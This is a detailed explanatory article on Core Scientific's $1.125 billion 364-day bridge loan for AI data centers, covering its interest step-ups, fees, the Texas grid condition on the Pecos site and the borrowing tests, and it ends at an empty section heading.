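# Core Scientific's $1.125 billion bridge loan for AI data centers

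## What Core Scientific borrowed and why it needed a short-term loan

Core Scientific, based in Austin, Texas, built large, power-hungry sites to mine bitcoin and now rents most of that capacity to firms running artificial intelligence computers. On 23 November 2026 it signed a secured loan of up to $1.125 billion and drew $925 million the same day. It disclosed the loan on 30 November. The loan is due after 364 days. It is a bridge loan because the company plans to repay it with longer-term financing that it has not yet arranged. It was the company's second bridge loan of 2026, after one of $1 billion in March.

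The lenders include Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and TD Securities, an arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank. They also arranged the deal as joint bookrunners, the banks that assemble a group of lenders and divide a loan among them, according to Basis Desk's *Core Scientific Signs Bridge Credit Facility via Wall Street* (2026), which the outlet's software wrote from the filed agreement. Morgan Stanley is also the administrative agent, which handles payments between the borrower and lenders, and the collateral agent, which holds the claim on the pledged property on behalf of all the lenders.

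The borrowers are two subsidiaries, Core Scientific Finance II and Core Scientific Finance III. According to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the listed parent company guarantees the debt, so the lenders can pursue the whole company if the subsidiaries fail to pay. The parent had borrowed directly in March, but because of the guarantee, the change of borrower matters less to the banks than the paperwork might suggest.

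Core Scientific may spend the money on general corporate purposes related to data center development. CoinLab's *Core Scientific secures $1.125B loan for AI data centers* (2026) lists equipment, energy deposits, real estate and pre-construction costs. (It also gives the due date as 23 November 2027, although 364 days from signing would be 22 November.) According to CFi.CN's Chinese market report *Core Scientific 11亿桥贷支持AI扩张* (2026), chief executive Adam Sullivan described the loan as important capital in a selective market. He expects to complete bond financing for the planned projects in early 2027.

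Core Scientific drew $925 million of the $1.125 billion loan on the first day, the most it could take. Bankers call this kind of loan a delayed draw, meaning the borrower may take the money in stages. Cape Fear Advisors lists the remaining $200 million among financings that still depend on an unmet condition, and each draw on it requires Core Scientific's shares to be worth at least $3.0 billion in total. Interest runs on drawn money whether or not the borrower has spent it, so drawing the $925 million at once suggests either that large bills were close or that the company wanted the cash in the bank before anything could prevent a later draw.

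### A bitcoin miner turned landlord

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add entries to the currency's public ledger, and the winners collect new coins. Mining takes a lot of cheap electricity and buildings that can carry off the heat. AI companies need the same things, and a site that already has a large grid connection can save them a long wait for a new one. Core Scientific, which went through bankruptcy as a miner, has been converting its sites to colocation, where it supplies the space, power and cooling, and the customer installs its own computers.

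Most of Core Scientific's shift from bitcoin mining to colocation happened within a year. In the third quarter of 2025, the company reported revenue of $81.1 million, including $57.4 million from mining bitcoin for itself and $8.7 million from hosting other people's mining machines. That leaves about $15 million for colocation. In the third quarter of 2026, colocation brought in $215.4 million of the company's $232.9 million in revenue, or about 92%, according to Ehsan's *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* (2026), while revenue from its own mining had fallen to $12.3 million. Colocation revenue rose nearly 60% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to Basis Desk's *Core Scientific Q3 Colocation Revenue Hits $215M* (2026).

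Sullivan told investors on 5 November that he expected the company to be out of mining by the end of the year. Chowdhary (2026), in *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026*, likewise writes that the company will enter 2027 solely as a colocation business. Ehsan notes, however, that management gave the date only on the call, and that the written release commits the company only to converting its remaining mining sites as circumstances allow. Mining now supplies so little of the revenue that a delay of a few months would hardly change the business lenders are evaluating.

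Data center landlords measure what they lease in megawatts of electricity rather than floor area. In the third quarter, Core Scientific was billing for 485 megawatts across five campuses, all leased to CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. CoreWeave has signed for 590 megawatts in total, and roughly 100 more were in testing before handover. Core Scientific puts the yearly revenue from the billed capacity at more than $700 million. Four quarters like the third would bring in about $862 million, so that quarter may have included income on top of the regular rent, such as electricity costs passed on to the tenant. The lower figure is safer for judging what the business can support.

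Core Scientific reported third-quarter net income of about $1.18 billion, five times its revenue. Ehsan traces this to a non-cash gain on warrants, which give their holders the right to buy new shares from the company at a fixed price. Under US accounting rules, a company may have to record such warrants as a liability and revalue them each quarter. When the share price falls, the warrants lose value, and the company records the drop in its liability as income. Core Scientific's shares closed at $11.38 on 5 November, down from a one-year high of $30.46, although part of that fall came after the quarter ended. The gain brought in no cash to pay builders or lenders.

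Adjusted EBITDA is a better guide. It measures operating earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation of buildings and equipment, with further adjustments that each company chooses. It was $133.6 million in the third quarter, about 57% of revenue, up from $41.1 million, or 25% of revenue, in the second quarter.

### Spending before rent

That margin is healthy for a landlord but far too small to pay for the next round of building. A data center developer spends heavily for a year or more before a site earns anything. It buys or leases land, puts down deposits to hold a place on the electricity grid, and orders transformers and cooling equipment that can take many months to arrive. It then has to build the halls, test them and hand them over before the rent begins.

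In its second-quarter results, Core Scientific (2026) announced 15-year agreements to lease approximately 530 megawatts at five sites to the chipmaker AMD. These leases begin in 2027 and produce no rent yet. They make up nearly half of the roughly 1.1 gigawatts that the company has leased out.

Core Scientific could not wait and pay out of earnings. In May 2026 a subsidiary issued $3.3 billion of bonds due in 2031 at 7.75% interest, which comes to about $64 million a quarter. Subtracting that from the third quarter's earnings of $133.6 million leaves about $70 million, before taxes and the interest on any other debt. At that pace the company would need more than three years to gather the $925 million it drew in one day. Earnings should rise as CoreWeave takes over the capacity now in testing, but AMD's leases begin long before three years are up.

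So the developer borrows, usually twice. The long-term money comes from project bonds, which investors expect to be repaid from the income of particular buildings. The 2031 notes, for example, are secured by substantially all the assets of the issuing subsidiary and five further subsidiaries, including Core Scientific Denton and Core Scientific Dalton. Creditors may seize this collateral if the borrower does not pay. The bondholders also have a first claim on the issuer's shares. Core Scientific ruled out a parent-company guarantee in its April 2026 filing on the offering, so the bondholders depend chiefly on those buildings and their rent.

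Bonds of this kind are hard to sell when the project is only a land purchase, a grid deposit and an order for transformers. Investors who will rely on a building's rent for years want a signed lease and a credible date for the first payment. The bridge loan funds the project until those are in place. The banks accept an unfinished project because they expect to be repaid within a year, and because the parent's guarantee gives them another source of repayment if the project fails.

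Core Scientific had already taken out one bridge loan and replaced it with bonds in 2026. It signed that loan on 4 March, also for 364 days. Morgan Stanley committed the first $500 million and JPMorgan the second, according to Cooley's *Core Scientific Closes $1 Billion Strategic Financing Facility* (2026), an announcement by the company's law firm. Under the plan in the April filing, the subsidiary would sell bonds and pay a large part of the proceeds to the parent, which would use some of that money to repay the bridge in full. The subsidiary sold the bonds in May, about two months after Core Scientific signed the loan.

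Bridge loans also have floating interest rates, unlike project bonds such as the 2031 notes, which pay a fixed 7.75% a year until they mature. A bridge loan's rate is SOFR (the Secured Overnight Financing Rate), which tracks what financial firms pay to borrow cash overnight against US government debt, plus a margin that reflects the borrower's risk. Core Scientific paid a margin of 2.5 percentage points on the March bridge loan, and the margin on the November loan started at 3.5. Both loans run for 364 days and Morgan Stanley had a leading role in each, so most of the increase probably comes from changes in the market between March and November.

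### The bond market in the autumn of 2026

Over the past year, data center developers have relied heavily on speculative-grade bonds, also called junk bonds. Rating agencies give this grade to borrowers they consider more likely to default, so investors demand higher interest rates. These rates can change quickly. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, described optimistic investors in June. Applied Digital, another developer, had just raised $1.59 billion at 7% for a data center that CoreWeave would use. The going rate the previous November had been 10%.

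By September, CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner developing a data center for Meta, had to offer investors large concessions to get financing, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Few tenants are stronger than Meta, so the concessions suggest that investors had grown wary of the developers themselves or of the amount of such debt on offer. In mid-October, bonds issued by CoreWeave, Core Scientific's own tenant, fell to distressed levels, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). Distressed prices are so low that buyers must see a real chance of not being repaid in full.

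The 2031 notes fell too. CFi.CN puts their price at the end of November near 93.2 cents on the dollar and their yield at almost 10%. The yield is higher than the 7.75% interest rate because a buyer at that price pays $932 for a bond that pays $77.50 a year and returns $1,000 in 2031. An investor who could earn almost 10% on Core Scientific's existing debt, secured on buildings that already brought in rent, had little reason to accept less in November on a new bond secured on buildings that did not yet exist. Bonds backed by AMD's rent instead of CoreWeave's might have done somewhat better, but they seem unlikely to have matched the terms of May.

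Core Scientific would have needed early money for the AMD sites in any market, and it had also taken a bridge loan in March, before a bond sale that went through. An inability to sell bonds therefore doesn't fully explain the new loan. The state of the market matters more to when the company replaces the loan with longer-term debt. Paying 10% instead of 7.75% on $1 billion of bonds would add about $22 million a year in interest for as long as the bonds last. By borrowing from banks for 364 days, the company avoided locking in the November rate for years, but it took the risk that the market would be no better in early 2027.

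## How to work out what the loan costs

The cost of Core Scientific's November bridge loan depends on when the company repays it. Interest builds up daily at a rate that rises over the months, while the main fees are the same whether the company keeps the money for three months or all 364 days. Any calculation of the total cost therefore has to assume a repayment date.

### The interest rate

The interest rate is a benchmark plus a margin, and the company knows only the margin in advance. The margin starts at 3.50 percentage points and, according to CoinLab, rises by 0.25 points after 90 days, then by 0.50 points after 180 days and again after 270. It will therefore be 3.75 points from about 21 February 2027, 4.25 from 22 May and 4.75 from 20 August until the loan falls due in November.

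Lenders include increases like these to get borrowers to refinance promptly. Core Scientific expects to complete its bond financing in early 2027. Selling the bonds on schedule would avoid nearly all of the extra interest, but a delay until autumn would leave most of it to be paid.

Over the full term the company would pay each of the first three margins for 90 days and the last for 94, which gives an average of about 4.07 points:

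(90 × 3.50 + 90 × 3.75 + 90 × 4.25 + 94 × 4.75) ÷ 364 = 4.07

On $925 million, the increases add about $5.3 million to a full term's interest, and about $3.0 million of that builds up in the last 94 days. (Lenders normally count a year as 360 days on dollar loans tied to SOFR, so 364 days cost slightly more than the quoted annual rate. The sums here follow that convention.)

The benchmark is Term SOFR, which differs a little from the overnight rate. CME Group's *CME Term SOFR Reference Rates* describes it as a daily set of forward-looking estimates for periods of one, three, six and twelve months. CME, a futures exchange operator, derives them from SOFR futures prices. A borrower on Term SOFR knows at the start of each interest period how much interest it will owe at the end. If traders expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates during that period, the borrower's rate includes the expected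 increase from the start.

### Fees and the interest reserve

In its filing on the November bridge, Core Scientific puts the commitment and underwriting fees at up to $15.19 million, or 1.35% of $1.125 billion. A commitment fee pays the banks for promising the money. An underwriting fee pays them for the risk that they can't pass parts of the loan on to other lenders. The actual fees could be lower, since 1.35% of the $925 million already drawn is only $12.49 million. The other $2.7 million may depend on whether the company ever gets the remaining $200 million.

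The company will also owe delayed syndication fees if the loan stays outstanding for long enough, but its summary of the terms omits the amounts. Syndication means selling a loan on to other lenders. The March bridge carried fees of the same kind. Core Scientific's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 6 March, a notice that US listed companies file after major events, dated the first fee to 106 days after closing, which would have been 18 June. The company planned to repay that loan from its subsidiary's April bond offering, so it probably never paid the fees. The same timetable would put the first fee on the November bridge at about 9 March 2027. Each quarter of a percentage point on $925 million would cost $2.3 million, so these fees could matter as much as the step-ups.

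Core Scientific can repay the loan early without a penalty, so it can stop paying interest as soon as it has the bond money. But it presumably won't get the commitment and underwriting fees back.

The lenders also require a reserve of $12,069,667.99 to cover two months' interest. The company can eventually use this money to pay what it owes, so the reserve isn't a fee. But at the loan's starting rate, borrowing $12 million and leaving it idle costs about $0.9 million a year, less whatever the account earns. If the company took both the reserve and the full fees out of its first draw, it would have about $898 million left to spend on data centers.

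### Finding the starting rate

The reserve has another use for anyone trying to price the loan. A sum exact to the cent must come from a particular interest rate, and it is easy to work backwards. Two months from 23 November is 61 days, so:

$12,069,667.99 ÷ $925,000,000 × 360 ÷ 61 = 7.70%

Taking off the margin of 3.50 points leaves a benchmark of 4.20%. That figure is an inference, so it needs checking against the market.

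The interest rate implied by the reserve at first looks about 0.28 points too high. Overnight SOFR was 3.92% on the day of closing, according to New York Fed data in Eastmoney's *美国纽约联储数据：11月24日担保隔夜融资利率报3.94%* (2026), and adding the margin gives 7.42%. On $925 million, the difference is around $2.6 million a year.

Most of it comes from the rate increases that traders expected. The Fed had raised rates by a quarter of a point in September and signalled another rise before the end of the year (Coen, *As Fed Hikes Rates for First Time Since 2023, Commercial Real Estate*, 2026). In early December, markets put the odds of a quarter-point rise that month at 90.9% and of a rise in January at 59.5% (EconoTimes, *SOFR at 4.02%; January 2027 Hike Priced at 59.5%*, 2026). Weighting each rise by its odds and the number of days it would apply gives an average overnight rate of roughly 4.15% for the three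 months after closing, and about 4.0% for the first month alone.

So 4.20% is plausible for three-month Term SOFR, but less so for the one-month rate. The estimate is rough, and the odds date from more than a week after closing, so there is little point in trying to be accurate to within 0.05 percentage points. Counting the two months as 60 days would give a starting rate of 7.83% and a benchmark of 4.33%, which is harder to reconcile with market rates. A starting rate of about 7.7% seems right.

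The length of the interest period can noticeably affect the loan's interest rate when traders expect rates to rise. CME Group's *Publication Delay Resolved* (2026) lists one-month Term SOFR at 3.67% and the twelve-month rate at 3.98% on 16 July, two months before the Fed changed rates.

Using an outdated benchmark causes a much larger error than using the wrong period. The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Lands $500M Loan at ~7.8% as AI Data Center Financing* (2026) used a SOFR of around 5.3% for March and arrived at 7.8% for the first part of the March bridge. But the rate table *CME Term SOFR interest rate* lists three-month Term SOFR at 3.69% on 18 March, which makes the cost about 6.2%. Later that month, the same outlet's *Core Scientific increases credit line to $1 billion with J.P. Morgan commitment* (2026) used a SOFR of 3.62% to 3.68% and put the rate at 6.1% to 6.2%. Core Scientific's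 rate therefore rose by about 1.5 percentage points to reach November's 7.7%, though comparing that figure with the mistaken 7.8% would suggest that bridge loans had become slightly cheaper.

### The cost of $925 million

The table assumes that Term SOFR stays at 4.20%, that Core Scientific pays the full $15.19 million in fees and that it draws nothing more. It leaves out the delayed syndication fees, so it probably understates the cost at the later dates. The first row may be complete, because none of those fees would be due by day 90 on the March timetable.

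| Repaid after | Interest | Fees | Total cost | Annualized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | $17.8 million | $15.2 million | $33.0 million | 14.3% |
| 180 days | $36.2 million | $15.2 million | $51.4 million | 11.1% |
| 270 days | $55.7 million | $15.2 million | $70.9 million | 10.2% |
| 364 days | $77.3 million | $15.2 million | $92.5 million | 9.9% |

If the company repays the loan after 90 days, it pays interest of $925 million × 7.70% × 90/360, or $17.8 million. Adding the fees brings the total cost to $33.0 million, or 3.57% of the loan. Ninety days is a quarter of a 360-day year, so multiplying by four gives the annualized cost of 14.3%. If the company holds the loan to maturity, the total cost is $92.5 million, or 10.0% of the loan, over slightly more than a 360-day year.

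Repaying after 90 days therefore saves almost $60 million but still produces the highest percentage in the table, because the fees are 1.64% of the $925 million however long the loan lasts. They add 6.6 points to the annualized cost over 90 days, against 1.6 points over the full term. The step-ups raise the annualized cost of a longer loan, but not enough to offset the effect of the fees. If the fees turn out to be only $12.49 million, the annualized cost falls to 13.1% for 90 days and 9.6% for the full term.

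The annualized figure is useful for comparing sources of money before signing, but its fall from 14.3% to 11.1% is no reason to delay repayment. Once Core Scientific has paid the fees, keeping the loan past day 90 costs it 7.95% a year on the money, plus any delayed syndication fee. Each extra day costs about $198,000 at the starting rate and about $230,000 after the last step-up. Even then, the interest rate would be 8.95%, about a point below the yield on the 2031 notes at the end of November, so the step-ups alone might not force the company to issue bonds in a bad market.

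Core Scientific also bears the risk that the benchmark moves. Each quarter-point rise in Term SOFR would add about $2.3 million to the cost if it lasted the full term. The 4.20% already allows for much of what traders expected the Fed to do by late February, so a December increase alone would change the table very little, though a longer run of increases would change it more.

The company can probably afford the interest, which would be $17.8 million for the first 90 days. That is about a quarter of the roughly $70 million in third-quarter earnings that remained after interest on the 2031 notes.

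### How the price compares with March and August

The March bridge is the closest comparison, because it was also a 364-day loan for developing data centers. Core Scientific drew Morgan Stanley's half on 5 March. It drew JPMorgan's half on 18 March, the day that bank joined the loan, according to Core Scientific's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 23 March. Under the agreement, the company could not use the money to repay other debt or pay dividends. It also had to put all the proceeds of new borrowing or share sales towards the loan, with some exceptions.

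In August, Core Scientific arranged two more facilities, with JPMorgan as agent. One is a revolver, which lets the company borrow up to $100 million, repay it and borrow again. The other allows up to $500 million of letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a third party if Core Scientific doesn't. The company intends to use these letters mainly to back its obligations to electricity utilities. Cooley's *Core Scientific Secures $600 Million Senior Secured Credit Facilities* (2026) gives the revolver's interest rate as SOFR plus 1.75 percentage points or, if the company prefers, an alternative base rate plus 0.75 points. The other terms come from Core Scientific's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 27 August.

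| | March bridge | August facilities | November bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $1 billion | $100 million revolver, $500 million of letters of credit | $1.125 billion |
| Price | SOFR + 2.50 points | Revolver: SOFR + 1.75 points. Letters of credit: 1.75% a year | SOFR + 3.50 points, rising to 4.75 |
| Step-ups | None in the company's summary | None in the company's summary | After 90, 180 and 270 days |
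| Main fees | Up to $7.5 million on the first $500 million (1.5%) | 0.25% a year on unused amounts, plus a 0.125% quarterly fee on letters of credit | Up to $15.19 million (1.35%) |
| Delayed syndication fees | From day 106 | None in the company's summary | Yes, amounts not in the company's summary |
| Length | 364 days | Three years, or four if the company chooses | 364 days |
| Borrower | Parent company | Parent company | Two subsidiaries, with a parent guarantee |

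Between March and November the starting rate rose from about 6.2% to 7.7%. Roughly a third of the increase, about half a point, came from the Fed through the benchmark, and the other point came from the lenders' higher margin. With the benchmark held at 4.20%, a full term's interest on $925 million would have been $62.7 million at March's flat margin of 2.50 points, instead of $77.3 million. The higher starting margin accounts for about $9.4 million of the difference and the step-ups for the other $5.3 million.

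The fees, by contrast, fell slightly, from 1.5% to 1.35%, although the March figure includes an exit fee and the November figure doesn't appear to. On the whole, the November lenders charged more and tied more of the cost to how long the company takes to repay. In March, the delayed syndication fees seem to have been the only charge that grew with time.

The August prices are harder to compare. A bank that issues a letter of credit pays out only if Core Scientific fails to pay, so the 1.75% is the price of a guarantee, with no SOFR on top. Using all $500 million would cost $8.75 million a year before the quarterly fee. Taken literally, a fee of 0.125% every quarter would add $2.5 million a year, but banks more often charge 0.125% a year and collect it quarterly, which would add about $0.6 million. The revolver is a loan with a low rate, but it is less than a ninth of the size of the November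 draw, and the company had borrowed nothing on it at closing. Banks often charge little for a small revolver to win a client's larger business, such as selling its bonds. So the rise from 1.75 points in August to 3.50 in November doesn't mean that lenders thought the company had become twice as risky.

The collateral had changed as well. In March, the lenders took a first claim on substantially all the assets of the parent and of the subsidiaries that guaranteed the loan. By November, the holders of the 2031 notes had first claim on the assets of the issuing subsidiary and five others, and the August lenders had first claim on substantially all the assets of the parent and its guarantors. The November lenders were therefore financing newer projects after other creditors had taken claims on much of the established business. That could justify a higher margin even in a calm bond market. The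 weaker market in the autumn may still be the main reason for the extra point, but the margins don't show how much each cause contributed.

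## How much of the loan can be used, and what unlocks the rest

For now, Core Scientific can use at most $925 million of the $1.125 billion November bridge, or 82%. The lenders are holding back the other $200 million under a clause called the Availability Block. Before Core Scientific can use that money, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's electricity regulator, must confirm that the company's site at Pecos, in West Texas, is eligible for Batch Zero, the state grid operator's first group review of large new users of electricity. The commission must also confirm that the site counts as base load, the most secure class in that review. Core Scientific then has to certify this to the lenders.

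Even after the block is lifted, Core Scientific can make each further draw only if it has a fully diluted market value of at least $3 billion and liquidity of at least $150 million. No more than half of what it borrows may go to Pecos.

| Condition | Requirement | Where an outsider could see trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Availability Block | Commission confirms that Pecos is eligible and counts as base load | Notices from the grid operator, papers filed with the commission |
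| Market value | At least $3 billion, fully diluted | The share price, on any trading day |
| Liquidity | At least $150 million | Quarterly reports, some weeks late |
| Pecos cap | No more than half of the borrowing | Only roughly, if the company reports spending by site |

### Why Texas reviews large users together

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas, or ERCOT, runs the grid that serves most of the state. Until this summer, engineers studied separately whether the grid could serve each large new user, and the answer depended on which other applicants they assumed would go ahead. The old system suited a queue of 40 to 50 projects, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*, but ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025 alone.

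The trade publication Utility Dive reported that by June 2026 ERCOT was tracking more than 438 gigawatts of connection requests, nearly 90% of them from data centers. That is about five times the Texas grid's record demand of 85.5 gigawatts, set in August 2023. Much of the requested capacity will presumably never be built, since a developer can apply in several places for one project. ERCOT now makes applicants disclose similar requests. But studying each request separately is a poor way to find out how many of the real projects would fit on the grid at the same time.

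On 18 June, the commission approved group reviews for users of 75 megawatts or more, according to ERCOT's announcement (2026). The rule took effect on 11 July, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). Batch Zero is a one-time study for projects that had already made progress under the old procedure, and later applicants go into Batch 1.

### What base load status is worth

In Batch Zero, ERCOT sorts each applicant into one of three classes: base load, studied load or not eligible. The class determines whether the applicant has to compete for grid capacity. Base load is a planning label here, though in the power industry it usually means demand that continues day and night.

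Developers first sent evidence to their local utility, by 10 July for base load status and by 24 July for studied load. ERCOT then assigns the classes. In the study, engineers treat base load as demand already on the grid, as the law firm Willkie explains in *ERCOT Approves Implementing New Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026). In a plain-language guide, ERCOT (2026) describes this as effectively preserving the capacity that earlier studies found for a project. The engineers then work out how much of the studied load the grid can carry on top of the base load.

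Each load in the study receives an allocation, which sets its peak demand for each year the study covers. The developer may therefore get less power than it asked for, or wait years for the full amount, and it won't know which until ERCOT delivers the results, due on 9 April 2027. The developer also gets an estimate of the financial security it must post for any transmission work its project requires, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope* (2026).

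There are several routes to base load status. One is for users that were taking power before 25 March 2022, and another is for those that started between then and 10 July 2026. Projects that haven't started can also qualify, but they need more evidence. ERCOT (2026) told the commission in August that, depending on the route, a developer may have to show that it controls the land, has a customer, has signed binding construction contracts and has ordered equipment that takes at least 18 months to arrive.

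### The pause in August and the December deadlines

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit all the data centers seeking a connection before letting them proceed. Developers that failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid, according to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026). ERCOT had planned to assign the Batch Zero classes by 7 August, but it announced the same day in *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026) that it would not, and it paused the study.

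ERCOT also stopped giving large data centers and cryptocurrency miners permission to switch on. Seventeen of them had completed every other step and together expected to need 6,608 megawatts at peak within five years.

On 20 August the commission gave ERCOT until the end of the month to assign conditional classes, which ERCOT would make final after the audit. ERCOT missed that deadline too, as it acknowledged in *Delayed Issuance of Batch Zero Conditional Classifications* (2026). Core Scientific announced its classes on 10 September. Ionic Digital, which wants to expand another West Texas site, announced its own the same day, according to The Energy Mag's *Ionic Gets Provisional ERCOT Status for 466-MW Texas Expansion*.

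The audit concentrates on users that have not yet started taking power. ERCOT sends them questions through their utilities, inspects some of the sites and lets developers explain inconsistencies. Users that fail the checks or don't reply lose their place in Batch Zero. Some probably will, given how poor the paperwork was over the summer. ERCOT had reviewed 290 technical models of how sites would behave on the grid, and only about 18% were acceptable at the first attempt, though developers had 24 days to correct a faulty model. ERCOT did not plan to advance any of the 21 requests to waive the requirement for a completed connection study.

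ERCOT planned to file its findings on 10 December, along with a second report on how data centers affect communities. That date could slip, because ERCOT's general counsel, Chad Seely, described it to the commission as a goal, Utility Dive reported. The commission was due to meet on 17 December. Projects remain on hold until that meeting, according to the credit news service Octus. As of 5 December, the commission had made no decision that would lift the Availability Block.

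In August, ERCOT did not ask to move the April deadline for the study results, but said it might later. *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, found no imminent effect on the April date "(yet)".

### Where Pecos stands

The load at Pecos falls into both classes. Core Scientific disclosed on 10 September that ERCOT had conditionally accepted the 300 megawatts already operating there as base load, through the route for users that started between March 2022 and July 2026. ERCOT conditionally classed another 300 megawatts, which the company has yet to connect, as studied load. Core Scientific has submitted all the documents and paid the collateral, but it won't know the final allocation, or how quickly it may increase its power use, until Batch Zero ends.

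The company's other Texas sites are in a stronger position. At Hunt, ERCOT conditionally accepted all 431 planned megawatts as base load because Core Scientific had finished the required studies, ordered equipment and begun construction. Denton's 297 existing and 74 additional megawatts don't need an allocation from Batch Zero. The second 300 megawatts at Pecos are therefore the company's only Texas power that has to compete for an allocation, which may be why the lenders singled out that site.

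Whether the block lifts soon depends on whether the lenders meant the existing 300 megawatts at Pecos or all 600. If they meant the existing 300, the site seems very unlikely to fail. In April, Core Scientific (2026) described that capacity as in use for bitcoin mining, which puts it well inside the window for its route, and the audit is mainly about users that haven't started. If the lenders meant all 600, the block could easily outlast the loan, because the second 300 megawatts lacks even conditional base load status. According to ERCOT, developers can dispute a downgrade only if they applied for base load.

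The narrower reading is more plausible. The lenders signed in November, more than two months after Core Scientific published the two classes. They would have had little reason to offer $200 million on a condition the company was already failing to meet.

It is also unclear who has to give the confirmation, because ERCOT assigns the classes but the commission oversees ERCOT. On 17 December the commissioners might accept the audit report without mentioning Pecos specifically, and the banks would then have to decide whether that counted as confirmation. The banks might prefer to wait for ERCOT's final classification or a letter from the commission.

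The wait matters because the loan is short-term. Confirmation in December would leave Core Scientific about eleven months to use the money. If the banks waited for the study results in April, the company might already have sold its bonds and repaid the bridge loan without borrowing the last $200 million. Until the commission rules, $925 million is the safer figure to compare with the company's building plans.

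The first things to look for are ERCOT's notice of final classes and new filings in the commission's Project No. 59142, where ERCOT requested its August extensions, according to *PUC Approval of Good Cause Exceptions Relating To Batch Zero Process* (2026). Core Scientific's certificate goes to the lenders, so the public may never see it. A $200 million draw should be visible, though, since in March the company filed a notice within days of drawing JPMorgan's half of the earlier bridge loan.

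### The cap on spending at Pecos

Core Scientific can spend up to $462.5 million at Pecos, based on the amount drawn so far. If it drew the whole $1.125 billion, that limit would rise to $562.5 million. The cap means a bad result at Pecos could damage only part of what the lenders have financed.

Lifting the block therefore adds only $100 million to what the company may spend at Pecos, even though the condition concerns only that site. Core Scientific could spend all of the new $200 million there only if it had spent no more than $362.5 million of the first draw at Pecos. If it had already reached the original Pecos limit, at least half of the new money would have to go elsewhere.

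The cap could become a problem if Pecos were ready to build faster than the other sites, because the company would have cash it couldn't spend there. Outsiders would probably learn of this late, from a slower construction schedule or a remark on an earnings call.

### The $3 billion market-value test

Anyone with a share price can follow the market-value test. Core Scientific has 322,236,200 shares, so before any adjustment for dilution:

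$3,000,000,000 ÷ 322,236,200 = $9.31 a share

The shares fell as low as $9.96 on 25 November, two days after the company signed the loan. At that price the company was worth $3.21 billion, and a further fall of 6.5% would have taken it to the $3 billion limit. It had been worth $3.67 billion at the closing price of $11.38 on 5 November, so it lost more than two-thirds of its margin above the limit in less than three weeks.

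The real limit is somewhat lower than $9.31 a share, because the test uses a fully diluted value. That means adding the shares that would exist if the holders of warrants and similar rights exchanged them for stock. With more shares in the count, each one can be worth less before the total drops below $3 billion. The additional share numbers in this table are only illustrations:

| Additional shares counted | Price at which the company is worth $3 billion | Fall from $9.96 needed to reach it |
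|---|---|---|
| None | $9.31 | 6.5% |
| 10 million | $9.03 | 9.3% |
| 25 million | $8.64 | 13.3% |
| 50 million | $8.06 | 19.1% |

The share count also depends on how lenders treat warrants. Core Scientific has two kinds of listed warrant, which let holders buy a share for $6.81 or for one cent. A one-cent warrant is almost the same as a share. For the $6.81 warrants, lenders could count every share the holders might buy, or they could use the common treasury stock method, which assumes that the company spends the holders' money on buying back its own shares. At a share price of $9.31, the holders of 10 million such warrants would pay $68.1 million, enough to buy back about 7.3 million shares, so only about 2.7 million would be added to the count. Without the loan's exact definition, $9.31 is best treated as a cautious warning level.

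Core Scientific also has to pass a $3 billion market-value test, based on the previous trading day's closing price, before it can borrow on its August revolver. The company's description of that test doesn't mention dilution, so if the share price fell, the revolver would probably become unavailable slightly before the bridge loan did.

The test applies only to new draws. If the company's value fell below $3 billion, the lenders could refuse to lend more, but they could not demand the $925 million back for that reason alone. At $8 a share, for example, the company would be worth about $2.6 billion on the undiluted share count, but it would keep the money already borrowed, on the same terms, until the loan falls due. Lenders can normally demand early repayment only after a default, such as a missed payment, a broken promise in the agreement or a bankruptcy.

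Core Scientific also has some choice over when to take the test. If the block lifts while the shares are below the limit, it can wait for them to recover, as long as the loan is still open for draws. It would gain little by selling new shares to raise its market value, because the proceeds would have to go towards repaying the bridge, as Cape Fear Advisors notes.

The greater danger is that the conditions fail together. An unfavorable ruling on Pecos would hurt shareholders as well as lenders, and the share price was so close to the limit on 25 November that a small fall from there would be enough to fail both tests.

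### The liquidity test

In the August agreement, Core Scientific and its lenders defined liquidity as unrestricted cash plus whatever the company can still borrow on its revolver. If the same definition applies to the bridge loan, an unused revolver would supply $100 million of the required $150 million, and the company would need only $50 million in cash. The $12 million interest reserve presumably wouldn't count, because the company isn't free to spend it.

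Core Scientific can't borrow on the revolver when its market value is below $3 billion, so a lender could argue that the $100 million shouldn't count under this definition during that time. The company would then have to find the whole $150 million in cash.

Core Scientific had just drawn $925 million, so it should have passed the test easily at the end of November. The test becomes harder to pass as the company spends cash on land, equipment and construction. It will want the last $200 million most when its cash is running low, but it can't wait until then to draw it. To be safe, it would have to borrow while it still had plenty of money, paying about $43,000 a day in interest at the loan's starting rate.

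Core Scientific will probably report its end-of-December cash balance in late February or early March, by which time it may have spent a good deal more. Under the August agreement, the company must also have $150 million of liquidity at the end of every quarter, whether or not it wants to borrow. Falling short of that would be more serious than losing access to the last part of the bridge loan, because it would breach an existing agreement, and a default on one loan often gives a company's other lenders the right to act.

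## What the money builds and who will rent it

CoinLab lists equipment, energy deposits, real estate and pre-construction work as uses for the November bridge loan. Particle.news' *Core Scientific Closes $500 Million Morgan Stanley Loan* lists nearly the same uses for the March bridge loan.

Utilities ask for deposits because they may have to build lines and substations for a customer that never arrives. Pre-construction work includes design, engineering, permitting and site preparation.

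Neither list mentions construction wages, a large part of the cost. The company can probably use the loan for those too, since it is for data center development in general. Still, the lists fit a plan in which the bridge loan pays for land, power and machines, and bond investors later pay for most of the construction.

### Which projects stand behind the loan

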